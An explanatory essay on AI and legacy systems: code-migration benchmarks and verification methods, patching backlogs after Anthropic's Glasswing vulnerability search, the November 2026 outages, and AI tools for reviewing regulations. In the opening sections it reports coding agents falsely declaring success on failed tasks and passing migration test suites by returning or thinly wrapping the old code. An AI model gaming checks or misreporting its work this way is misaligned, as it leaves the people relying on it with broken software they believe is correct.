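### Wrong answers that look right

In April 2026, Factory, a company that sells coding agents, published *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026), a benchmark of hundreds of tasks on old software. Of these tasks, 46 percent are in COBOL and 32 percent are in Java 7, which dates from 2011. The rest are in BASIC, Fortran, assembly language and an early standard of C. In each task, the agent has to fix a bug, add a function or migrate a program, and hidden tests check the result.

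Factory tested 12 combinations of model and agent, and its *Legacy Bench* page reports that they solved between 16.9 and 42.5 percent of the tasks. Factory's own agent scored highest, using OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, while OpenAI's agent solved 39.4 percent with the same model. In late September the page still showed results from April. Stronger models have come out since those tests, so today's agents would probably solve more of the tasks.

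In 97 percent of the agents' failures, according to Tchourakov and colleagues, the agent had compiled the program, run it, looked at the output and declared success. If that figure held for the best agent, and it also declared success whenever it had succeeded, about 57 percent of its declarations of success were wrong. In one payroll task, an agent's program calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125. The error carried over into the totals, yet the program passed 24 of 29 tests.

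Tchourakov and colleagues attribute this to feedback. A faulty Java program often stops and reports where it failed, so the agent can try again, while a COBOL program with a wrong deduction keeps running. The explanation is plausible, and 31 of the 44 tasks that no model solved were in COBOL. However, they describe the agents' ability to fix and write COBOL as "near zero", which isn't entirely consistent with the leading model solving 34.8 percent of the COBOL tasks.

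### Tests that already exist

The weakest way to check a migration is to run the old system's tests on the new program. Passing them shows only that the new program gives the right answers in the cases they cover. Bun had plenty of such tests, but many legacy systems have hardly any.

Even a large set of tests can miss a failed migration. Hong and colleagues recorded the original programs' behaviour in 130,118 checks and required each migrated version to pass all the checks for its project. In 30 of 520 attempts by eight models, the agent passed every test without a real migration, for instance by returning the old code or wrapping it in a thin layer of the new language. Of the 340 attempts that did replace the old code, 58 percent passed at least 99 percent of the tests, but only 26 percent passed all of them.

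That left 88 migrations with perfect scores. Six other agents then had an hour each to find a case in which the old and new versions behaved differently, and they found at least one for 60 of the 88. The median successful search took 17 minutes.

A perfect test score was therefore weak evidence that the replacement behaved like the original. But the experiment also supports the view that AI will clear away legacy systems, because it shows that agents can find faults as well as introduce them. An organisation could run such a search for weeks and fix the faults it found.

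### Replaying old inputs

A system that has run for decades often has records of its past inputs, even if nobody wrote tests for it. Engineers can feed past transactions to the old and new versions and compare the results. This covers odd cases that no tester would have invented, but not cases that have never come up.

Setting up the comparison can be a project in itself. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (September 2026) describes how the French AI developer moved 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 reservoir-simulation code to C++ for a European energy operator. The code had no test suite and no central documentation. Before letting agents translate anything, Mistral added routines that save the Fortran program's state at chosen points, and built a framework that loads the saved state into the C++ version and checks that both compute the same numbers. The client's reservoir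 engineers picked the intermediate values that mattered.

Mistral needed three attempts at the translation. It first gave each Fortran subroutine to one agent and let the agents work unsupervised for a week. The result ran, but it was Fortran in C++ syntax, with the same global variables and jumps. In the second attempt, separate agents planned, wrote, tested and reviewed the code. The quality improved, but the agents got stuck on difficult bugs. In the third, a person directed the agents through the program one module at a time.

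The more the agents improved the code's structure, the harder it became to check against the original, because its lines no longer corresponded to the old ones. The only way to tell whether the two versions agreed was to compare their numbers at the checkpoints. This account comes from Mistral, which sells the agents it used.

Business programs are hard to replay because they constantly consult databases and other programs, whose contents have changed since the original run. In *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026) replaced these outside systems with a prepared list of answers for each test, which the COBOL and Java versions both read in order. They used this method at American Express on a COBOL program of 33,429 lines. The team used no customer data, so AI agents invented the inputs, producing 849 test cases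 that covered 78 percent of the program's branches (the possible outcomes of its decisions). Comparing the two versions exposed 61 defects. After repairs, the Java version matched the original on all 849 cases.

The team then planted 450 faults in the Java code, and the same comparison detected 47.6 percent of them. It caught every deleted write and every deleted call in the code that the tests reached, but it missed the changes to rounding and precision. COBOL's unusual decimal arithmetic makes such errors likely in a translation.

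The team planted ten kinds of fault in equal numbers, and nobody knows how common each kind is in practice, so the 47.6 percent does not estimate the share of real faults that a replay would catch. The 849 cases included only runs that ended normally, so they did not test what the Java version does when the COBOL program would have stopped with an error.

### What a million clean replays prove

If the new program gives a wrong result on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance of a clean run, in which *n* independent replays all match, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the largest error rate that is still plausible after a clean run. Then *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were higher, a clean run would have had less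 than a 5 percent chance.

One million clean replays are therefore consistent with an error rate of up to 3 per million, which for a tax agency with 150 million accounts would mean up to 450 wrong accounts. To lower that limit below one account, the agency would need more than 450 million clean replays, three times its number of accounts.

Computing time need not be an obstacle. The 849 comparisons at American Express took about 12 minutes on one workstation, or under a second each. At that speed, a thousand machines could replay 150 million accounts in a day and a half. The agency would then know whether the two versions give the same results on all of last year's data, but not whether they will do so on next year's data, which will be different.

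Even 450 is too optimistic. The formula assumes that each replay is a random draw from the inputs the new system will receive, but a million transactions from March include no year-end closing and no 29 February. It also assumes that the comparison detects every mismatch. If the comparison detects only half, the bound doubles to 900 accounts.

Rare cases are a problem even when the sample is perfectly random, because the bound limits the total number of errors but not where they fall. A rule for the survivors of workers killed in a particular kind of accident, for example, might apply to one account in ten million. A million random replays will miss such a rule about 90 percent of the time. The agency has about 15 such accounts, and the new program could get all of them wrong even if the replays showed no errors and its overall error rate was very low.

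### Symbolic execution

Engineers can look for rare cases directly instead of waiting for one to appear in a replay. In symbolic execution, a tool runs the program with unknowns in place of actual inputs. At each decision, the tool records the condition for each outcome. A solver then looks for an actual input that meets all the conditions along a given path.

Rosenbaum's *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* describes a Medicare program for hospice payments that applies a formula when a claim has more than 0 and fewer than 32 units. When asked to list the program's rules, Claude Code left out the "more than 0", so a migration based on its list would pay for claims with no units. Replays would reveal the mistake only if they included such a claim. Symbolic execution would find separate paths for no units, 1 to 31 units, and 32 or more, and would produce a test for each.

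In *SEDCoT*, Entin, Gu and colleagues (2026) used this technique to improve translations from COBOL to C. They knew of no open-source tool that generates tests from COBOL in this way, so they used an indirect method.

1. A language model writes a readable C translation and corrects it until it compiles.
2. GnuCOBOL, a conventional compiler that follows fixed rules, turns the same COBOL program into C that is faithful but very hard to read.
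3. A symbolic execution tool derives test inputs from the hard-to-read version, and the language model suggests more.
4. The original program and the readable translation both run on these inputs, and the model gets up to two attempts to repair any differences.
5. For differences that remain, a procedure called delta debugging cuts each failing input down to a minimal one that still fails, and the model tries once more.

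Entin and colleagues tried this on 319 programs with four language models, then ran about 500 fresh tests on each program. The procedure raised the average share of these tests that the models' translations passed from 29–39 percent to 58–72 percent, which was at least 12 percent higher in relative terms than the best earlier method achieved. The tests from symbolic execution reached slightly fewer branches than the model's own tests but led to better repairs, because they contained more extreme inputs. This means the share of branches that a set of tests reaches is a poor guide to how many faults it will find.

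No translation passed all of its final tests, but many of the tests fed the programs scrambled text and unprintable characters. In a real payroll system, another program might filter these out first. The language models were also small and old, and the best of them was GPT-4o-mini. On the other hand, the COBOL programs were short, with a median length of 32 lines.

Longer programs are much harder for symbolic execution. Thirty independent yes-or-no decisions in a row allow about a billion paths, and the American Express program has 3,806 branch outcomes. A tool can explore only a fraction of the paths through a program that size. One test per path also doesn't show that the two versions agree on every input that follows that path. For example, a payment of exactly $10 will not reveal a rounding error.

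GnuCOBOL, which translates COBOL into C, passes 9,700 of the 9,748 tests in a standard COBOL suite. An organisation that only wants to move its programs off the mainframe can therefore get versions that behave almost identically to the originals without using AI. But almost nobody can maintain the C that GnuCOBOL produces. It turned one simple program into 283 lines, where a person would have written about 20.

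### Proof

A formal proof is a mathematical argument, which a computer can check, that old(*x*) = new(*x*) for every input *x* in some set *D*. Ferenczi and colleagues point to earlier work by Pnueli and others, who prove the correspondence separately for each translation, so nobody has to trust the translator, whether it is a person, a compiler or an AI.

No general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. This follows from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, and it applies to a superintelligence too. The limit matters less here because an organisation needs a proof for only one pair of programs, and it can write the new one in a way that makes the proof easier.

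Deciding what to prove is the harder part. Somebody has to choose *D*, the set of inputs that matter, and decide when two results count as the same. Ferenczi and colleagues ignored cosmetic differences in what the programs displayed. Tchourakov and colleagues count a missing line break at the end of a file as a failure, because the system that receives the file may reject it. Both choices are reasonable, but neither follows from the original program's code. A proof also holds only as long as its assumptions about the compiler, the database and everything else the program uses remain true.

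In a straight port, the old program can serve as the specification, but a proof that the new program matches it also shows that the new program has the same bugs. Ferenczi and colleagues accept this limit for their replay tests, which establish compatibility rather than correctness. Checking correctness requires a specification that doesn't come from the old code.

### What a superintelligence would still have to find out

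A superintelligence could arguably remove the whole problem by writing the proofs, searching for counterexamples better than any team of testers, and working out from the surrounding systems which inputs matter. Much of this argument is convincing, because weak tests, unexplored paths and missing proofs mostly come from a shortage of skill and effort. Present agents already find faults in most migrations that pass every fixed test. Given the code and an exact description of the machine it runs on, a superintelligence could very probably write a new program and prove that it matches the old one.

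Some requirements, however, are not in the program. For example, a benefits office's old system might list certain families twice in an annual report, and a clerk might cross out the duplicates before sending it on. A new system would list every family once, as any sensible specification would require. But the clerk would still cross out an entry for each of those families out of fifteen years' habit, and so remove them from the report.

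A superintelligence could discover the clerk's habit by asking, or by comparing the office's reports with what the next agency received. It could question thousands of clerks at once and would notice patterns that a human analyst would miss. But it would need access to the people and records, and the clerk might not think to mention the habit. If no copies of the corrected reports survive, it might have to wait until the clerk corrects another one.

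In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that documents cannot preserve this sort of understanding. He thought that programmers mainly produce a theory in their own heads, and that code and documentation are secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the activities it supports, why each part is the way it is, and how best to fit in a change. One of his examples was a second group of programmers who wanted to extend a compiler. They had the full code, ample documentation and advice from the original group, but still proposed patches that the original group saw at once would spoil the design. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that nobody can revive it from documentation alone. He thought a new team would often do better to start again.

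One reply to Naur is that he was writing about human readers, who have limited time and patience, while an AI can read everything that survives and run the program millions of times to see what it does. At Mistral, more than a hundred agents documented the Fortran program using the old PDFs, starting with the smallest routines and working up to those that call them. In a self-published benchmark, Kalmantic tested the claims in AI-written documentation of 200 COBOL programs by running the programs. General models, including GPT-4o, scored 86 to 90 percent.

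A check of this kind catches false claims but misses rules that the documentation leaves out. In Rosenbaum's test on an outpatient payment program of 18,835 lines, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 mentioned only 24 to 35 percent of the paragraphs, the named blocks that make up a COBOL program. In three runs it extracted no rules from the main payment calculation. In the run that listed the most rules, it gave a 2016 payment limit as $1,300 when the code has $1,288. Rosenbaum's company, Swimm, works on understanding legacy code and favours a different kind of tool, so it has an interest in the result. It had also removed the programmers' comments from the code. The test used a single agent making about 70 tool calls, which is a poor test of what AI can recover. Agents that went through the program routine by routine, as Mistral's did, would probably have skipped much less.

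Naur's argument is strong against reconstruction from documents alone, but a capable AI could use other sources. The original programmers learned how their program fitted into the world by working with the people who used it. A superintelligence could do the same if those people are still there and willing to talk. It would need a theory that predicts what breaks when someone changes the program, even if that theory differed from the one the original team had in 1975. Engineers can test this by making changes in a copy and checking the predictions.

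## Installing changes in systems that must keep running

A new program that works in a copy of the system helps nobody until someone installs it in the real one. Banks, hospitals and air traffic controllers cannot stop work for a month to do this, so they must change the system while people are using it or during the few hours when hardly anyone is.

Small changes raise the same problem as whole replacements. The most common is a patch, which repairs a fault in software, often a security flaw. In 2026 AI began to find security flaws much faster than before, so patching is now a test of what happens when one step speeds up and the others don't.

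### From a finished patch to a working system

When a supplier releases a patch, an organisation that uses the software typically goes through six steps.

1. Staff carry out triage. They find out which machines run the faulty version, whether an attacker could reach them, and how urgent the repair is.
2. The owner of each affected system, or a committee that reviews changes, decides whether to allow the change.
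3. Engineers install the patch on a copy of the system and test whether the programs that depend on it still work, which is a small version of the equivalence testing that a migration needs.
4. They wait for a maintenance window, a period such as Sunday night when the system may be slow or unavailable.
5. They install the patch and restart the program or the whole machine, and other systems reconnect to it.
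6. If something breaks, they roll back, which means restoring the previous version.

Patching one unimportant server may take an hour. Across a large organisation it takes weeks, according to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine. Most of the organisations its author talks to can list their applications but not the software libraries inside them, so even triage can fail.

A patch is usually easy to roll back, but a migration gets harder to roll back the longer the new system is in use. Once customers have made payments on the new system, the old one no longer has their correct balances. Going back means losing those payments or copying them into a system that wasn't designed to receive them.

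### Gradual replacement or one cutover

Cutover is the switch of live work from an old system to its replacement. An organisation can switch everything at once, or move one function or one group of customers at a time. If a bank with five million customers moves 1 percent of them first, a fault nobody noticed in testing affects 50,000 people instead of all of them.

Gradual replacement has its own drawbacks. Both systems have to run for months or years, and a payment from a customer on the new system to one on the old system has to pass through a temporary connection that the bank must build, check and eventually discard. Moving a small group of customers first also doesn't reveal faults that appear only under full load.

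The British bank TSB chose something close to a single cutover in 2018. It had been renting its systems from its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group, and was moving to a platform run by SABIS, an IT subsidiary of TSB's new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell. After postponing the move once, TSB transferred its customers' data over a weekend in April. The data arrived intact, but the platform began to fail immediately.

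The failures affected every branch and a significant proportion of TSB's 5.2 million customers, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, one of Britain's two main bank regulators. TSB did not return to normal until December, and it paid £32.7 million in compensation. In 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority and the other main regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the bank a total of £48.65 million for how it managed the project and its supplier.

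The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB's board, reported in 2019 that the new platform ran in two data centres but only one had been tested under heavy use. The report also criticised the board for not questioning the plan to move most customers at once. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure SABIS was ready.

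AI could have helped TSB by simulating millions of customers logging in, reading every defect report, and alerting the board that nobody had tested the second data centre. But the board would still have had to heed the warning and accept another delay. AI would also make the temporary connection cheaper to build, so more organisations could afford to move gradually.

### Flaws found faster than owners fixed them

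In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to search important software for security flaws. Anthropic itself also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Volunteers maintain much of this software.

Within a month, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand software flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, concludes that progress on software security is now limited by how fast people can verify, report and patch flaws, and no longer by finding them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

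The backlog has grown since then. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to a copy of its figures posted to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, the totals had risen to 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, reported flaws rose by about 650 a month and patches by about 100, so the number of reported flaws without a patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

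VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, gives a much lower count of fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September. That is about 0.6 percent of the 37,966 flaws that Anthropic's models had reported finding. VulnCheck also tracks entries that credit Anthropic in CVE, the standard public catalogue of security flaws, and had found 442.

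These figures count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 37,966 | Possible flaws that Anthropic's models produced | How many are real |
| 6,009 | Those that outside security firms confirmed, out of 6,376 they reviewed | The status of the other 31,590 |
| 5,087 | Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers, 3,225 of them directly from Anthropic and possibly including false alarms | How many confirmed flaws are still waiting for a report |
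| 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch | How many users have installed it |
| 217 | Entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger | Why the other 412 patched flaws do not have that mark |
| 442 | Entries in the CVE catalogue that credit Anthropic | Flaws that maintainers fixed without a catalogue entry |

VulnCheck's figure of 0.6 percent is unfair to maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. A better measure is 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12 percent. That is still low, but many of the reports are recent, and maintainers usually get 90 days before details become public. Anthropic's reports may not have prompted all of the patches, because VulnCheck found several entries in the ledger where the patch seems to have come out before the report.

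Public tallies miss most of what companies do with their own software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that they omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some partners and does not include how many flaws they fixed. Outsiders cannot check it, and the security expert Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withholds the details.

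Some companies fix their own code quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing a Mythos model. In the first three weeks of a separate Anthropic product for businesses, customers used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership, since a business can change its own code without waiting for a volunteer to read a report. The model was no better at repairs than the one searching open-source software, so the quicker results are good evidence that part of the delay in fixing open-source software is not technical.

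### What the reports cost to check

Each report also takes time to check, even when it turns out to be wrong. Anthropic sent 45 reports to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 published reports, the curl project had by early November rejected 19 as not security flaws, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine, according to VulnCheck. Even if it confirms all nine, it will have confirmed only 15 of the 34, a much lower share than the 94 percent of findings that Anthropic's outside firms confirmed. However, those firms may not have checked the reports that curl received, and they count a real bug as valid even if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it.

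Severity ratings are unreliable too. According to VulnCheck figures cited by KIberblick, Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. If nearly every flaw is rated urgent, the ratings don't help anyone decide what to patch first.

The number of flaws disclosed across all software has also grown sharply. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a report in The Register that the 2026 total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. The total includes flaws found by people and by AI, whether or not anyone has fixed them, but not those that companies fixed without announcing them. The 442 entries that credit Anthropic are only about 0.5 percent of the year's CVE entries, so Glasswing's public reports explain very little of the rise. Other AI tools may explain more, but we can't tell how much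 from the total alone.

The surge in AI-prompted patches may not last. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs in November that it had peaked, according to a headline that Hendrix and Faler list. Old code contains a finite number of flaws, so a fast enough search should eventually find fewer, although new code will add more.

### Patches in 45 minutes

AI can already write many patches quickly. In August 2025 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven systems worked through more than 54 million lines of code without human help. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they found 54 of 63 planted flaws and wrote patches for 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and a task cost about $152.

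By comparison, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw found by its model at two weeks, about 450 times as long. That ratio exaggerates how much time AI would save. The two weeks presumably include waiting for maintainers to find time, and patches in the competition did not have to be accepted by a maintainer or supported for years afterward. The competing systems also left 20 of the planted flaws unpatched, though today's models are considerably stronger than those of August 2025 and would probably leave fewer.

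A maintainer who receives a good patch along with the report of a flaw has less to do, but she still has to check that the patch fixes the flaw without breaking something else. Then everyone who uses the software has to install it. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found.

### The November 2026 outages

In November several large organisations had serious outages within a few days, and some people blamed the rush to patch. Microsoft's e-mail and other services failed on Thursday the 12th. On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for four and a half hours, the longest halt to US air travel since the attacks of September 2001. United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had software problems on Monday, as did Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) on Tuesday.

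The NSA outage is the only one that the evidence links to patches for a flaw found with AI. In a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patches for a flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites. The flaw could let attackers take control of servers remotely. Clayton said that some systems were "not coming back as expected" after upgrades and that handoffs between systems were failing. The NSA described a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance and said that its most important functions kept working. Both descriptions can be true, since installing patches is maintenance. People familiar with the NSA's classified communications network said that it appeared to be working again by 20 November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

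October is the best-supported date for the discovery of the PHP flaw, though accounts differ. The mid-November Reuters report puts the discovery in the previous month, and Hendrix and Faler list a 23 October CNBC story about a worldwide scramble over critical PHP flaws. The discoverers may have known before the public did. If Clayton and CNBC meant the same flaw, the NSA was still dealing with the patches more than three weeks after the news broke.

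The other outages had different explanations, or none yet. Konkel (2026) reports in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* that old technology caused the halt to air traffic, which delayed more than 10,000 flights. Officials found no sign of an attack or of a connection with Microsoft's outage. Apple blamed an internal update for its outage and ruled out an attack. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, called the incidents completely unrelated and said there was no evidence of malicious activity.

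The Washington Sun reported that the NSA and Wall Street executives had privately told members of Congress that fixes for flaws found by AI temporarily overwhelmed their systems. Reuters could not verify this. Many of the affected organisations had also cut staff, but Reuters found no evidence that the cuts caused the failures.

Anyone responsible for a system that must keep running has to weigh the risk of changing it against the risk of leaving it alone. The NSA and Apple both employ highly skilled engineers, yet both lost service after changing systems that had been working. At the FAA, old equipment failed before anyone had replaced it, but Congress had also warned that the agency's accelerated modernization was badly organised and could itself cause outages.

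### A backlog in numbers

Discovering software flaws faster can make things worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose that an organisation learns of 1,000 real flaws a month in the software it uses and installs fixes for 260. The number of open flaws grows by 740 a month, reaching 12 × 740 = 8,880 after a year. The table below shows how this result changes if AI speeds up discovery, installation or both.

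| Change | Found per month | Fixed per month | Open after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 260 | 8,880 |
| AI doubles discovery | 2,000 | 260 | 20,880 |
| AI doubles installation | 1,000 | 520 | 5,760 |
| AI doubles both | 2,000 | 520 | 17,760 |
| AI quadruples installation | 1,000 | 1,040 | 0 |

Doubling the rates of both discovery and installation doubles the backlog, because the gap between them doubles. Even if the old code had no flaws left to find after the first year, the organisation would need another 34 months to install the remaining 8,880 fixes at the original rate.

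The backlog matters less if most of its flaws are harmless. VulnCheck knows of attackers using only two of the 442 flaws whose CVE records credit Anthropic. If 100 of the organisation's 1,000 monthly flaws are dangerous and its staff can tell which ones, they can fix all 100 and another 160. But if they rely on ratings that mark 915 of the 1,000 as serious, they will have to choose among those with little information about which are dangerous. Better triage could therefore reduce the danger as much as faster installation would, without extra restarts.

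Writing patches faster has no effect in this example if the maintenance windows limit installation. The organisation could put more patches into each window, but that raises the risk of an outage. With one window a week, 260 fixes a month come to 60 per window, and 1,000 a month come to about 230. If each patch has a 0.1 percent chance of causing an outage, independently of the others, the risk per window rises from about 6 percent to about 21 percent. To keep it at 6 percent, AI would have to make each patch about four times less likely to cause an outage. That seems achievable with thorough testing, although this calculation ignores the possibility that patches interfere with each other.

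### Delays that more capable AI could remove

Much of the delay in 2026 came from a shortage of skilled people's time, as those who expect AI to clear away old systems would predict. Anthropic says human review is the slowest part of its process and that it is holding confirmed flaws it has not yet had the capacity to report. An AI that judged flaws as well as Stenberg does could discard the false alarms before they reached him. It could also work out which libraries an organisation runs, write the patch and test it on a copy of every affected system overnight.

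AI could speed up coordination too. When one system restarts, others have to reconnect in the right order, and the staff who run them may work for different organisations. An AI with access to all these systems could rehearse the sequence and suggest a time that suits everyone. But the owners of a classified network may refuse that access or grant it only after a long review.

Some delays come from physical equipment. Infosecurity Magazine cites a water utility with a controller certified in 2011 and a hospital with an infusion pump whose manufacturer has changed hands twice. Often the source code and the supplier are both gone. A superintelligence might reconstruct the program from the device, but a technician may still have to visit each pump to install the repaired version. If the device cannot run it, a factory has to make a new device.

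To get around this, the same article recommends altering the compiled program so that attacks on the flaw fail even though the flaw remains. It argues that this requires no rewrite and no new certification. The claim about certification is doubtful, because a regulator may well treat an altered program as a changed device. Where the regulator accepts the method, it could protect equipment that nobody can patch in time.

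How much downtime a change causes depends partly on how the system was designed. A website that runs on a hundred servers can restart them one at a time without its visitors noticing, and some operating systems can take certain patches without a restart. An organisation with only one old machine for a job has to stop the job to restart the machine. AI could design a second machine to take over during repairs, but the organisation would have to buy it, install it and come to trust it before it could restart the old one without an interruption.

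Permission can be quick if the owner gives it in advance, as millions of people do when they let their phones install updates overnight without looking at them. Owners of critical systems have reason to be more careful. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says that, for now, a person must approve every patch that the company's security product for businesses suggests.

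Owners could relax such rules as evidence builds up. By the same arithmetic as for clean replays, an AI that had installed 1,000 comparable patches without an outage would probably have a failure rate below 0.3 percent. Thousands of organisations that shared their results could collect that much evidence in days. A hospital might still want a record from its own equipment, which would take about four months at 60 patches a week.

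## Shortening rules, permits and agency procedures

An agency that has rewritten its software may still have to apply a rule that almost nobody there wants. Only certain people can lawfully remove the rule, and they may disagree about it. The rule may be a statute, which a legislature passes, or a regulation, which an agency issues under a statute. Agencies also publish guidance on how they apply both, and can usually withdraw it much more easily.

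Removing a federal regulation in the United States takes seven steps.

| Step | What people have to do | Where the delay comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rule | Search statutes, regulations and guidance for every provision on the subject | Information |
| Interpret it | Work out what it requires and whether a statute demands it | Mostly information, but also disagreement where the statute is ambiguous |
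| Judge its effects | Estimate who pays, who benefits and what would go wrong without it | Information about the effects, disagreement about how to weigh them |
| Decide | Choose to keep, change or repeal it | Disagreement |
| Follow the procedure | Publish a proposal with reasons, take public comments, answer them and publish a final rule | Information, plus a fixed wait that gives opponents time to object |
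| Survive a court challenge | Defend the repeal against people who sue | Disagreement |
| Change the practice | Get staff, forms and software to stop following the old rule | Mostly information and habit |

A permit for a single project, such as a block of flats, involves similar work. Officials find the rules that apply, judge the project's effects, hear objections and sometimes defend their decision in court.

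### Finding obsolete rules in San Francisco

In the 1980s the US Justice Department tried to count all federal crimes and gave up after two years. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues use this example in *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (2025) to show that governments often don't know what their own laws contain. At RegLab, a research group at Stanford University, they built an AI system called STARA to find out. It splits a legal code into provisions and attaches to each one the headings, definitions and cross-references that affect its meaning. A language model then checks every provision against the question and extracts the relevant details.

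San Francisco began using STARA when one city department wanted to know which of its reporting duties were outdated, according to Apolitical. The City Attorney's Office widened the request to every report that city law requires. STARA searched about 16 million words and found 528 required reports. That number had more than doubled since 2000, while the city's workforce had grown by about 10 percent. City Attorney David Chiu said the city would probably never have attempted the search without STARA.

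His office then asked the departments which reports still served a purpose. The resulting 351-page proposal would delete or merge 174 reports (the Daily Journal's figure), or about 36 percent of those that the city could amend this way. One was a report every two years on newspaper racks. These cuts are only proposed, so they do not count as repeals.

Reporting requirements like these are among the easiest rules to remove, because they mainly burden officials and few outsiders depend on them. Even so, the proposal left about 300 of the amendable reports unchanged. Some of those may be useless reports that somebody defended, but their share of the total suggests that people use much of what looks like clutter.

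The search itself has become very cheap. The chip maker NVIDIA's developer blog cites a research task that took two people 8 to 13.5 hours and cost $3,000. STARA did it in 20 minutes for about 86 cents.

Surani and colleagues say that STARA can be up to three times as accurate as a general-purpose AI system on complex legal searches. That comparison doesn't measure how many rules STARA misses, but a search for San Francisco's advisory bodies and commissions gives a better idea. STARA found all 111 that officials knew of and 33 more. By the same calculation as for clean replays, finding all 111 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 2.7 percent. The true rate could be higher, because a forgotten commission is presumably harder to find.

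STARA also found more than 11,000 reporting duties in federal statutes, including thousands missing from the official list. If Congress cut 36 percent of them, the share San Francisco proposed to cut from its own, it would remove about 4,000. But Congress enacted 3,359 new ones in 2017 and 2018. At that pace, it would replace the 4,000 in less than two and a half years, though some of the new duties may end after a single report.

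### Virginia's AI review

In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, started a pilot in which AI agents look for regulations to streamline and guidance to shorten. His office's announcement, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025), calls it the first such statewide review in the United States. The order also requires agencies to use AI when they review existing regulations every four years.

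The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *ORM Achievements* says that agencies have since reduced or streamlined over 119,000 requirements, or 35.7 percent. Three quarters of that reduction came before the AI pilot, since agencies had already reached 26.8 percent when it began, according to Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to ‘supercharge’ streamlining regulatory requirements* (2025). *ORM Achievements* does not attribute the rest to AI, and a "streamlined" requirement may still exist in a simpler form.

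AI may nevertheless have sped things up. The first 26.8 points took about three years, or 0.7 points a month. If agencies achieved the other 8.9 by January 2026, when Youngkin left office, the pace doubled to about 1.5 points a month. But agencies would also hurry in a governor's last months, and some of those changes must have been under way before July. AI had much less left to do on guidance. The Washington Examiner's *Virginia expands use of AI to cut red tape under Youngkin order* reports that agencies had already cut its length by 47.9 percent before the pilot, and the total has since risen only to 49.2 percent.

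### The DOGE deregulation tool

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wanted to use AI to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and expected about 100,000 of them to be worth cutting. It hoped to finish by 20 January 2026. The Washington Post found the plan in a DOGE presentation from July 2025, and Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* reprints parts of the Post's report.

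DOGE tried the tool at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). DOGE's guide for HUD's staff, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), describes how the AI fills in a spreadsheet with one row for each section of HUD's regulations. The AI records whether a statute requires the section and recommends deleting all, part or none of it. The AI's instructions run to more than 8,000 words and contain nine criteria. Some are legal, such as whether the section has a clear basis in the statute. Others call for political judgement, such as whether the costs to private parties seem to outweigh the public benefits.

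HUD's staff could overrule the AI, but DOGE had made deletion the default. An employee had to write three or four sentences of explanation to keep a section the AI had marked for deletion, but only one to delete a section it had marked to keep.

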